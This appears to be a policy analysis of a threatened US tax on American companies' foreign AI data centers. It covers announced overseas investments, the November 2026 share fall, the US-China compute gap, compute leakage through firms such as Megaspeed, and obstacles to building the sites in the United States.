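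Even so, €4.8 billion in 2027 is a large increase. Amazon's *AWS fact sheet Germany* puts its investment in the Frankfurt region at €9.6 billion from 2014 to 2023, with another €8.8 billion planned from 2024 to 2026. The 2027 figure is over 60% higher than the 2024 to 2026 average of about €2.9 billion a year.

Amazon has a second group of German data centers in Brandenburg, the state around Berlin. They house its European Sovereign Cloud, which it runs separately from its other regions. The first part is already running, and Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the service, according to its *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. Moving the service to Virginia would defeat its purpose of keeping European customers' data in Europe.

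For both German sites, the tax would depend on what counts as building. The Frankfurt region has been operating since 2014, and the new money will expand it. If Trump's tax applied only to new campuses, Amazon might owe nothing on the €4.8 billion. If it applied to any new construction, Amazon would owe tax on most of that money, and if it also applied to equipment, Amazon would owe tax on nearly all of it.

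### The main projects

Amazon's biggest European plan is in Spain. In March 2026 the company added €18 billion to an earlier commitment of €15.7 billion, for a total of €33.7 billion (Amazon, 2026). The money is for data centers in Aragón, a northeastern region where Amazon already runs cloud services. Amazon will build in the province of Teruel and add facilities in Huesca and Zaragoza, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest $21B more in Spain with focus on data centers* (2026). The plan also includes facilities that supply the data centers with servers. Amazon says the money will "expand and support" its infrastructure, so some of it is probably for running costs.

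Amazon's plan to spend $48 billion in India between 2026 and 2030 also covers more than data centers. It includes an extra $13 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure that Amazon announced in June, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Amazon raises India bet to US$48 billion*. ServerNews' *Amazon инвестирует в ИИ-инфраструктуру Индии ещё $13 млрд* (2026) reports that AI and cloud spending comes to a little over $21 billion, or about 44% of the total. The extra $13 billion is for AWS data centers around Mumbai and Hyderabad.

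Other companies made similar announcements in 2025. Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India over four years, and Google promised $15 billion over five. The table lists the main projects in Europe, Asia and Latin America, leaving out Google's Finnish plan and the projects in Canada and the Gulf. It includes some commitments from 2024 that are still running.

| Company and place | Announced sum | Stage | Who provides the building |
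|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Frankfurt | €4.8 billion in 2027 | Expansion of a running region | Not stated |
| Amazon, Brandenburg | Over €7.8 billion | Running, with more planned | Not stated |
| Amazon, Aragón (Spain) | €33.7 billion | Running, with new sites planned | Amazon |
| Amazon, Mumbai and Hyderabad | Over $21 billion, 2026–2030 | Expansion of running regions | Not stated |
| Amazon, Japan | About $15 billion, 2023–2027 | Expansion of running regions | Not stated |
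| Amazon, Malaysia | $6.2 billion by 2038 | Running since 2024 | Not stated |
| Amazon, Mexico | $5 billion over 15 years | Running since January 2025 | Not stated |
| Amazon, Chile | Over $4 billion over 15 years | Due to open by the end of 2026 | Amazon |
| Microsoft, India | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029 | Announced December 2025 | Mostly Microsoft in Hyderabad |
| Microsoft, United Kingdom | $30 billion, 2025–2028, half of it capital spending | Announced September 2025 | Microsoft; Nscale at Loughton |
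| Microsoft, Sines (Portugal) | $10 billion | Announced November 2025 | Start Campus, a local developer |
| Microsoft, Narvik (Norway) | $6.2 billion over five years | Contract signed September 2025 | Nscale and Aker |
| Google, Visakhapatnam (India) | $15 billion, 2026–2030 | Announced October 2025 | Google with AdaniConneX and Airtel |
| Google, Germany | €5.5 billion, 2026–2029, including offices | Announced November 2025 | Google at Dietzenbach |
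| Google, Belgium | €5 billion over two years, including staff | Announced October 2025 | Google |
| Oracle, Germany and Netherlands | $3 billion over five years | Announced July 2025 | Not stated |
| Oracle, Japan | Over $8 billion over ten years | Announced April 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Narvik (Norway) | Not stated for OpenAI | Announced July 2025 | Nscale and Aker |
| OpenAI, Argentina | Up to $25 billion | Letter of intent, October 2025 | Sur Energy, a local developer |

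The sums are hard to compare or add up because some cover two years and others fifteen, and several include offices, salaries or electricity. The 2025 announcements may also be out of date, since plans in this industry change quickly. OpenAI's announcements are probably the least reliable, since its plan for Argentina rests on a letter of intent.

The companies usually announce how much they will spend rather than how much power a site will draw, which would be a better measure of computing capacity. But Google described its Visakhapatnam campus as gigawatt-scale, and OpenAI's partners planned an initial 230 megawatts at Narvik and up to 500 megawatts in Argentina.

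Meta is missing from the table because it has recently built mostly in the United States. It owns four data center campuses abroad, in Sweden, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore, and all were running or under construction well before the current boom. Unless Meta plans to expand those campuses, a tax on new foreign sites would cost it little, which might give it an advantage over Google.

The table understates how many sites are involved, because companies announce big national programs but open many ordinary data centers without announcing them. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas*, Microsoft alone added 24 data centers on five continents in the three months to September 2026, though some of those were in the United States.

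### How much of the spending is foreign?

None of the companies publishes a simple figure for its spending on data centers abroad, so any estimate is rough.

Amazon's announced investments in six foreign countries add up to about $21 billion a year. The German plan is worth about $5.4 billion in 2027, and the Indian one averages a little over $4 billion a year. The Spanish one adds about $4 billion a year if Amazon spreads it over ten years. Three older programs add roughly $3 billion a year in Japan, $2.6 billion in Australia and $2 billion in the United Kingdom.

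Ehsan puts Amazon's expected 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion, so the six countries would account for nearly 10% of it. The foreign share of Amazon's data center spending could well be higher, because the estimate leaves out every other foreign country and the $220 billion also covers warehouses and delivery vans. But the announced sums probably include running costs, which don't count as capital spending.

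In January 2025, Microsoft said it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the year to June 2025, more than half of it in the United States. The foreign share could therefore have been anything below 50%. At 40%, Microsoft would have been spending $32 billion a year abroad, several times what its large national announcements would suggest. This is another reason to treat Amazon's 10% as a low estimate.

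According to its annual report, Alphabet had about $185 billion of property, equipment and leased assets at the end of 2024, with about $46 billion (25%) outside the United States. These assets include offices, but most of the value is probably in data centers. The foreign share of new spending may be lower, because Alphabet has greatly expanded its American construction since then.

The $15 billion that Google plans to spend in Finland over two years would be less than 4% of its parent company Alphabet's capital spending over that period, at the recent rate. Alphabet recently spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, Ehsan notes, or about $205 billion a year at that rate. The company could afford either to cancel the Finnish project or to pay a modest tax on it.

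There is no good comparable estimate for Oracle or OpenAI. Both depend heavily on buildings that other companies own, so even a complete list of their property would miss much of the foreign capacity they use.

### Owned and leased sites

A large AI data center can involve three or more companies. One puts up the building, another buys the chips, and a third pays to use them. A tax on US companies that "build" abroad could fall on any of them, or on none if the companies that put up the building and buy the chips are both foreign.

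Microsoft's project in Sines, Portugal, is a good example. Start Campus, a Portuguese developer, provides the site. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, installs and runs the equipment, and Microsoft pays for the computing power. Microsoft has similar arrangements with Nscale at Loughton, near London, and at Narvik, Norway, where Nscale works with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. Microsoft isn't building a data center in Portugal or Norway in the ordinary sense of the word, though both projects would be much smaller without it.

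Amazon's plan for Aragón would be much harder to keep out of the tax, because Amazon plans to build there itself. Google's site in Visakhapatnam is an intermediate case, because its Indian partners, AdaniConneX and Airtel, are helping to build the campus and its connections, while Google supplies the AI systems.

Oracle's foreign sites would be difficult to classify. The company has said that it generally doesn't own its data center buildings but does own the equipment inside them. It would therefore owe a tax on chips and servers but not one on construction. The choice of what to tax matters because the equipment costs far more than the building. That choice would also determine whether Google could avoid most of the tax in India by leaving the construction to its partners.

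A narrow tax on building could have strange results. Equinix and Digital Realty are American companies that rent out space in their data centers around the world. Both would owe the tax on a new data center in Paris even if every tenant was a French bank, while a British landlord would owe nothing on a new one next door even if it rented the whole building to Microsoft.

American companies would then have a reason to sell their planned foreign sites to local developers and rent them back. The companies would keep the computing capacity, and the United States would gain neither jobs nor much tax revenue. The rent would have to include a profit for the developer, and the companies would have less control over the buildings, but this would probably still cost less than a tax that really was "tremendous".

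Ehsan also points out that Trump did not say whether the tax would apply to US companies' foreign subsidiaries. Large companies usually own foreign property through local subsidiaries, as Google does in Finland, so a tax that excluded subsidiaries would collect almost nothing.

The White House could close these gaps by taxing any US company that uses foreign computing power, whoever owns it. But that tax would also apply to American banks, airlines and retailers that rent a few servers in Frankfurt to serve their German customers, and Trump has given no sign that he wants to tax them.

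### How the companies reacted

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI appear to have been as quiet about the threat as Google. None of the six seems to have canceled or delayed a foreign project because of it. A public complaint might only remind Trump of the idea. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Ehsan reports.

Companies reacted much faster to the Commerce Department's written rules of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips. At least two chipmakers suspended some shipments because of the rules, according to a Financial Times report that Deutscher cites.

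### Can the threat explain the fall in shares?

The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell 3.70% on 20 November, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a higher proportion of technology companies, fell 5.28%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The threat may not have caused these falls, because investors had plenty of other reasons to sell.

AI shares had been falling for more than a week. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reports that by 17 November the S&P 500 had fallen for four straight trading days and Nvidia had lost 17% since the start of the previous week. AI shares fell again on 19 November because investors worried that the boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

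The biggest news for investors on the 20th was a Reuters report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, was examining possible problems with Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day. It was also unclear who would run the company. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, quotes Trump as saying he would like Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia for decades, to apologize and "go back".

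Newsweek published Mollman's report of the threat at 12:49 p.m. in New York. The S&P 500 had been close to flat earlier in the day and then fell steadily through the afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff* (2026). This timing is consistent with the threat having caused the fall, but investors were also reacting that afternoon to Reuters's report of an SEC probe. Nvidia was already down 12% by 3:17 p.m., according to Phillips's *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* (2026). Separating the effects of the two events would take more than daily figures, though minute-by-minute prices might be enough.

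A better test is whether shares in the companies with the most foreign data centers fell further than the rest. The table compares the S&P 500 with the five companies that Ehsan identifies as clearly exposed.

| Company | Change on 20 November | Difference from the S&P 500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −2.70% | +1.00 |
| Microsoft | −2.77% | +0.93 |
| Amazon | −4.10% | −0.40 |
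| Equinix | −4.89% | −1.19 |
| Digital Realty | −6.63% | −2.93 |

Alphabet's shares fell least of the five, although Trump had already complained about its Finnish project by name and it should have fallen most if investors took the threat seriously. Microsoft also did better than the market, and Amazon did only slightly worse. Nvidia's sharp fall pulled the index down, which makes the other companies look a little better by comparison, but even allowing for that, there is little sign that their shares fell further because of the threat.

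The two landlords are the best evidence that the threat had some effect, because renting out data centers is their whole business and they own many abroad. They are in the S&P 500's real estate sector, which must have lost less than 3.5%, since Xinhua lists only two sectors as the leading losers and the smaller of those losses was 3.5%. Digital Realty therefore fell at least three percentage points more than its sector. However, investors who thought the AI boom was ending would also have sold data center landlords. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips mostly in the United States, fell 12%, and a tax on foreign sites can't explain much of that.

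The threat might have worried investors without visibly moving Alphabet's share price. The company was worth about $3.35 trillion, so even losing the full $15 billion it plans to invest in Finland should lower its shares by less than half a percent, which is far too little to detect on a day when the market moved by almost 4%. Only a tax on all of Alphabet's foreign data centers would have a large enough effect to detect, and investors may have thought that unlikely.

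Stocks soon recovered most of their losses. On Monday, 23 November, the next trading day, the Nasdaq rose about 6% as Huang returned to run Nvidia, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed higher; Technology leads, Energy lags* (2026). By 30 November the Nasdaq was about 2.5% higher than at its last close before the briefing. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that Alphabet gained 7.35% that day after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best available.

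The recovery doesn't prove that the threat had no effect, since prices might have risen further without it. But the market fell on bad news about Nvidia and rose on good news, while the threat remained unchanged. *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge* (Sinkewicz, 2026) also attributed the fall to the wider sell-off in AI shares. The threat probably explains very little of the fall, except perhaps the two landlords' losses.

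## Would keeping data centers at home help the United States stay ahead of China?

Keeping data centers at home would probably add little to America's lead over China. The United States already hosts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute, and bringing its companies' foreign sites home would barely change that share. Chinese companies use American chips in third countries, but in the best-documented case the chips were in a Malaysian company's building and a Singaporean company ran them, so Trump's tax would not have applied to either company. The argument for building at home is strongest for the few very large sites that train the most advanced models, and weak for a site like Google's in Finland.

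### Trump's argument

Trump has made his argument only in fragments. He said that "Whoever wins SI wins", that China "will take all of them" if data centers go abroad, and that letting chipmaking leave the country had been very destructive. SI is his new name for AI, which he announced on 29 September after a lunch with AI executives, telling reporters "It's not AI, it's SI", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

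The slogan implies a race with one winner. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) explains how compute could decide such a race. As AI improves, it does more of the work of AI research, so a country with more compute can run more artificial researchers and experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its military. If this is right, a lead in compute could grow by itself, and a president has reason to care where the chips are.

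China may have different priorities in AI from the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and human-level AI, but it describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in making models efficient and getting people to use them. Competition for users takes place largely in other countries, where American companies need data centers to serve some of their customers. Trump's goal of staying ahead of China could therefore be a reason to build more data centers abroad.

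His comparison with chipmaking has some merit. The US share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to about 12% in 2020, by the industry's own estimate, and Washington has since spent tens of billions of dollars trying to bring factories back. But data centers are easier to replace than the most advanced chip factories, which required skills built up over decades and mostly belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Google would own its Finnish data centers and fill them with the same chips it uses at home, and it could build another one elsewhere in two or three years.

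Trump's remarks could mean that China gains access to computing power through data centers abroad, that someone could seize those data centers or cut them off, or that having computing power at home gives the United States control, jobs and leverage. How much these points matter depends partly on how big the American lead already is.

### How far ahead is the United States?

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union.

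More recent estimates are higher. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly seven to one. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China.

The gap is much smaller when ordinary data centers are included. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, and counts over 24 gigawatts in China. But gigawatts are a poor measure of AI computing capacity, because old servers can draw as much power as others that have far more of it.

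The most detailed comparison is between two sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a November study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and the campus is one of the country's biggest AI sites.

Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the campus and measured its cooling equipment, which shows roughly how much heat the servers give off and therefore how much power they use. They left out one of the campus's three zones because it had too little cooling to hold many powerful AI chips. The other two had four finished buildings with room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of the four seemed to be running. They then worked out which chips were probably inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months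 for installation.

The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Researchers usually convert such figures into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5. Horinger's estimated total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

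SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

| What the estimate compares | US advantage over China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI compute by location, 2025 | About 5 to 1 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
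| AI compute, October 2026 | About 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Compute capacity, November 2026 | About 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency |
| Compute for training, October 2026 | About 16 to 1 | IFP, in ServerNews |
| Power capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 | About 2 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | About 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |

Comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is, because Chinese compute is spread over many places. IFP estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, and Horinger would be less than 2% of that. A ratio of seven or nine to one probably better reflects the gap between the two countries.

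China is short of chips, but for now it has more than enough electricity to run every chip it can make. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, another Epoch AI study (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think this power could help China narrow the gap.

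Moving American data centers home would barely change these ratios. In 2025, only about 11% of advanced AI compute was outside both the United States and China. If all of it had been in the United States, including the sites that foreigners own, the country would have had about 6.1 times as much compute as China instead of 5.4 times. A Google data center adds to the compute that American companies control whether it is in Muhos, Finland, or in Virginia.

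The move could even shrink the lead for a while if the American replacements had to wait longer for power.

The American advantage in compute also produces a smaller lead in models than one would expect from the ratios. Wang puts the American labs six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors, and IFP puts them about six and a half months ahead. IFP attributes the narrow gap partly to distillation, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. Distillation uses a model's answers, so an American company can't prevent it by keeping its servers in the United States.

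### Do foreign data centers leak compute to China?

Chinese companies get a lot of compute from other countries. American export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but until November they did not fully cover Chinese companies that used chips located abroad over the internet. Deutscher connects Trump's remark about China with reports that Chinese companies train their models this way in Malaysia.

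IFP estimates that Chinese companies are renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s from foreign clouds this year, more than a fifth of the compute available to them. It expects this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million. These estimates are rough because neither the cloud providers nor their Chinese customers publish the figures, but they suggest that Chinese companies' use of foreign compute is substantial and growing.

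The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out AI chips. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Jensen Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia in November because of reports about Alice Huang's links to him.

*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the New York Times's account of Megaspeed's business. The Chinese technology company Alibaba promised to be a customer, and Megaspeed used that promise to raise money for Nvidia chips, which it put in data centers run by other companies. Alibaba and its own customers could then use the chips remotely. At one site in Johor, Malaysia, the Malaysian conglomerate YTL built the data center and a Megaspeed subsidiary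 ran the chips for Alibaba.

Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They covered $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, appears in some of the largest. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Other entries cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

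The records do not show who ultimately used the compute, and Reuters found nothing in them about hardware reaching China. Megaspeed has denied breaking any laws. The US government blacklisted it and Apex on 23 November, and Alibaba disputes the decision about Apex.

The companies that built the Johor data center, ran its chips and rented them were all Asian. American companies were involved as sellers. Nvidia made the chips, and Megaspeed bought equipment from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to the Chinese company Inspur. A tax on American companies that build data centers abroad would not have cost any of these companies anything.

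American cloud companies have had Chinese customers too. In 2024 Reuters found public tenders in which Chinese universities and research institutes sought restricted chips or AI services through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The Information reported the same year that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. A server in Texas can therefore provide computing power to Chinese customers as easily as one in Johor if the operator accepts them.

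Smuggling is a different problem. Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Two people told the New York Times that chips meant for data centers like the one in Johor sometimes ended up in China. Smuggling requires a buyer willing to ignore it, and Google has far more to lose from that than a three-year-old company in Singapore.

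Trump's tax could make it easier for forbidden customers to use AI chips abroad. The US government can severely punish an American operator for serving them, and the operator keeps the records that investigators need. If American companies sold their foreign data centers to local companies to avoid the tax, US officials would have less control over who used the chips.

Restricting who can rent compute abroad would do much more to keep the United States ahead than taxing foreign data centers. If Washington could cut off all the foreign compute that IFP expects Chinese companies to rent at the end of 2027, China would lose almost a third of its total compute. The Commerce Department's November rules on remote access are meant to address this, but the administration has been loosening other controls. Since January, American companies have been able to apply for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200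 chips to China, ServerNews reports, and every chip they sell adds directly to Chinese compute.

### Could somebody seize the sites or cut them off?

A foreign data center is within reach of a foreign government, and sometimes of that government's enemies. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March showed that the risk is real. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who generally favor building abroad, warn against depending too much on Gulf states because of this risk and those states' ties to China. Like Trump, they compare data centers to chipmaking, arguing that after paying to bring one critical technology back from a dangerous region, the United States should not send the next one to another dangerous region.

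Seizing a data center would be less useful than seizing an oil field. Companies replace AI chips every three to six years, and a government that seized the chips would soon need spare parts and software from the companies it took them from. The loss would still hurt the owner, but a company with sites in several countries would lose only part of its capacity.

Theft of a model would be worse, because anybody who copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it on other chips. Spies can attack a data center in any country, but the US government can vet staff and protect a site more easily at home. This protection matters most for training sites, which hold unreleased models. It matters less for sites that run older models, and hardly at all for a server that stores a German retailer's accounts.

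Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think that a country hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could gain some of the power that oil exporters have, if it could credibly threaten to switch the data centers off. This is a fair argument against letting any one foreign country host too much.

But American ownership of data centers abroad also gives the United States leverage. A data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya still depends on Microsoft for its models and updates, and on American companies for most of its chips. If Microsoft left, the United States would lose some influence in Kenya, though it would gain some control over Microsoft.

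Trump can reasonably want the jobs in the United States, but they have little to do with the lead over China. Google would get the same amount of compute from the same data center whether it hired electricians in West Virginia or in Kajaani, Finland.

### Who would replace the American companies?

The strongest argument against Trump's plan is that American companies would lose foreign customers if they moved their data centers home. Customers bound by data residency rules would need another local provider, perhaps a Chinese one. Switching clouds is expensive, so those who chose a Chinese provider might stay with it for many years and use Chinese models as well. American companies would lose revenue they need to pay for chips and researchers, and Chinese companies would gain some of it.

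Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the United States does not have enough electricity to build all the world's AI data centers alone. It generates less than China, but together with its main allies and India it generates much more. They want a loose coalition of democracies in which, for instance, Canada supplies hydroelectric power and northern Europe supplies wind power and cold air. If the United States doesn't organize this, they expect its partners to make their own arrangements, some with China.

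Chinese cloud companies want the business. On 23 September Alibaba announced that it would open its first cloud regions in Turkey, the Netherlands and Finland within a year, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This was about eight weeks before Trump's threat, so Alibaba was not reacting to it. Alibaba is also expanding in Malaysia, Germany, France and the United Arab Emirates, and wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, not far below what all of China has today.

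ByteDance plans a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, using a local telecom company's existing data centers, and Tencent has signed a preliminary agreement there. Huawei scheduled 30 November for the foreign launch of a service that rents out AI computing clusters. Ma quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese researcher, as saying these companies used to serve mainly Chinese businesses abroad but now compete for local customers.

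It is less clear that Chinese companies can deliver enough compute. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home. Alibaba can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips for a Finnish data center without an American license, which is presumably why it paid billions to rent them in Southeast Asia. It can offer Finns ordinary cloud services and run modest AI models for them, but it couldn't soon replace €13 billion of Google's infrastructure.

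For now, European and Asian companies are more likely to build the data centers that American companies would have built abroad. Firms such as Nscale can buy Nvidia chips, and local landlords already build data centers for American tenants. The United States would still sell the chips and probably the models, and China would gain little, but American cloud companies would lose customers.

Both sides therefore seem to overestimate what China can supply. Trump's claim that China "will take all of them" is very unlikely to come true in the next year or two, and so is the warning that Huawei would immediately take over any market Google left. The danger could grow later. Huawei has brought forward the release of its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, and Somala and Bye expect its products to improve substantially by 2030, though not enough to catch up with Nvidia. A country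 that chooses a cloud provider this year may still be using it in 2030.

### The administration's program to export AI

The Trump administration has itself argued that America should supply the world with AI. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for exporting American technology to all countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that they would otherwise turn to rivals. Trump signed an executive order the same day to set up a program for these exports.

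The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. Each package includes chips and servers, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans and loan guarantees. In October 2025 the department asked companies for advice on how to run the program.

The program has developed slowly. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how the program would work in practice. They were equally unsure about Pax Silica, an administration initiative to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries, and thought its data center plans might focus mainly on the Gulf.

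The tax would conflict with both this program and Trump's Quad announcement unless American companies only sold equipment and models for locally owned data centers. A similar arrangement let Megaspeed supply Alibaba, so Washington would need to vet the owners carefully.

### Which sites have the best reason to stay home?

Several security analysts support building data centers in friendly countries while keeping chips from China. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, recommended enforcing export controls more strictly and expanding American computing capacity abroad to draw undecided countries closer to the United States. Fedasiuk (2026), writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* that the United States should export compute, "just not to China".

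IFP places more importance on building at home. Since 2024 it has urged the federal government to make it easier to build the largest AI data centers in the United States, partly to protect the models inside them. It also wants tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign clouds. But wanting the largest training sites to be in the United States doesn't imply support for taxing cloud data centers in places like Frankfurt.

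The Biden administration tried to write this distinction into law in January 2025. Under its "AI diffusion" rule, large American cloud companies could get a general permit to install advanced chips abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter of it outside a group made up of the United States and 18 close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

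Limits like these deal with the more serious risks by keeping most compute at home and stopping any one risky country from hosting too much, but they still let companies serve customers in allied countries. They would probably not have stopped Google from building in Finland, one of the 18 allies. About three-quarters of Alphabet's property and equipment was in the United States at the end of 2024. If its AI chips were distributed in a similar way, its US share was well above the required half.

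The case for keeping a data center at home is strongest if it trains the most advanced models, is large enough to matter by itself, and would otherwise be in a country that is close to China or exposed to attack. A gigawatt training campus in the Gulf could meet all three conditions. It would also lose little by moving to the United States if it could get power there just as quickly, because training doesn't have to be near customers.

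Google's Finnish project meets few of them. The project is large, but it is in a NATO country, Google says the sites will serve European people and businesses, and nothing links them to Chinese customers. Trump would have a better argument if Google planned to train its best models at Muhos, but neither he nor the company has said that it does.

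## Could the United States host the projects instead?

The United States could almost certainly find room for one project like Google's in Finland, which would probably need less than a third of the power of the data center Meta is building in Louisiana. Finding room quickly for everything US companies plan to build abroad would be much harder. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, and voters have turned against data centers, favoring limits in 52 of 53 ballot measures on the subject in 2026. Trump wants communities to accept the projects in return for money, but one of the two deals he cited is only an offer, and many of the people who would get the money don't want the data center.

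### What a project would need

A company that gave up a foreign site would need land, permits, power, water and the consent of nearby residents to build in the United States. The federal government controls little of this. Trump has ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits, but towns, counties and states make most of the decisions that can stop a project.

Google's sites at Muhos and Kajaani in Finland together cover about 2,400 acres. In Marana, Arizona, a campus a quarter that size led to a referendum petition and two lawsuits, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Officials in Frederick County, Maryland, rezoned 838 acres for data centers. Opponents needed 15,611 valid signatures to put the decision to a vote and collected more than 21,000.

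A state agency usually has to approve the air pollution from a site's generators and the runoff from its construction. Water needs depend on the cooling system. Cooling by evaporation saves electricity but uses a lot of water, which is a particular problem in dry states such as Texas.

Getting power is usually the slowest part of building a data center. There doesn't seem to be a national average for how long data centers wait for a grid connection, but in 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that large ones might wait up to seven years. A project that joined such a queue today could wait until the end of 2033, while Google plans to make its Finnish investment in 2027 and 2028. Google could save time by expanding an American site that already has a connection.

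Installing gas turbines on site avoids this wait, but large turbines also have a years-long backlog, so some developers buy many small ones. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) describes a $24 billion data center that SpaceX wants to build at Starbase, Texas, with 35 turbines of roughly 21 megawatts each, or about 750 megawatts in total. Small turbines generally burn more gas per unit of electricity, so getting power sooner this way tends to cost more and pollute more.

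### How Americans voted

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections, counted 53 data center measures in 13 states through November 2026, according to Bragg. Voters favored limiting development in 52 of them. Most of the votes took place on 3 November, the day of the midterms, when voters in 10 states sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local measures.

Ballotpedia (2026) counts a result as favoring limits if voters either approved a restriction or rejected a measure that would have helped development. Some of the votes were only advisory.

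Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures on the ballot in November. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out almost any site built for AI. Illinois voters also decided against data centers on all seven of their measures. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

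The 52 out of 53 figure exaggerates how united Americans are. Referendums mostly happen where opponents are organized enough to demand one, and residents who are happy with their town's data center have no reason to vote on it. Polls are a better guide, and they also show strong opposition. Mesa cites a Gallup survey from March in which 7 in 10 Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

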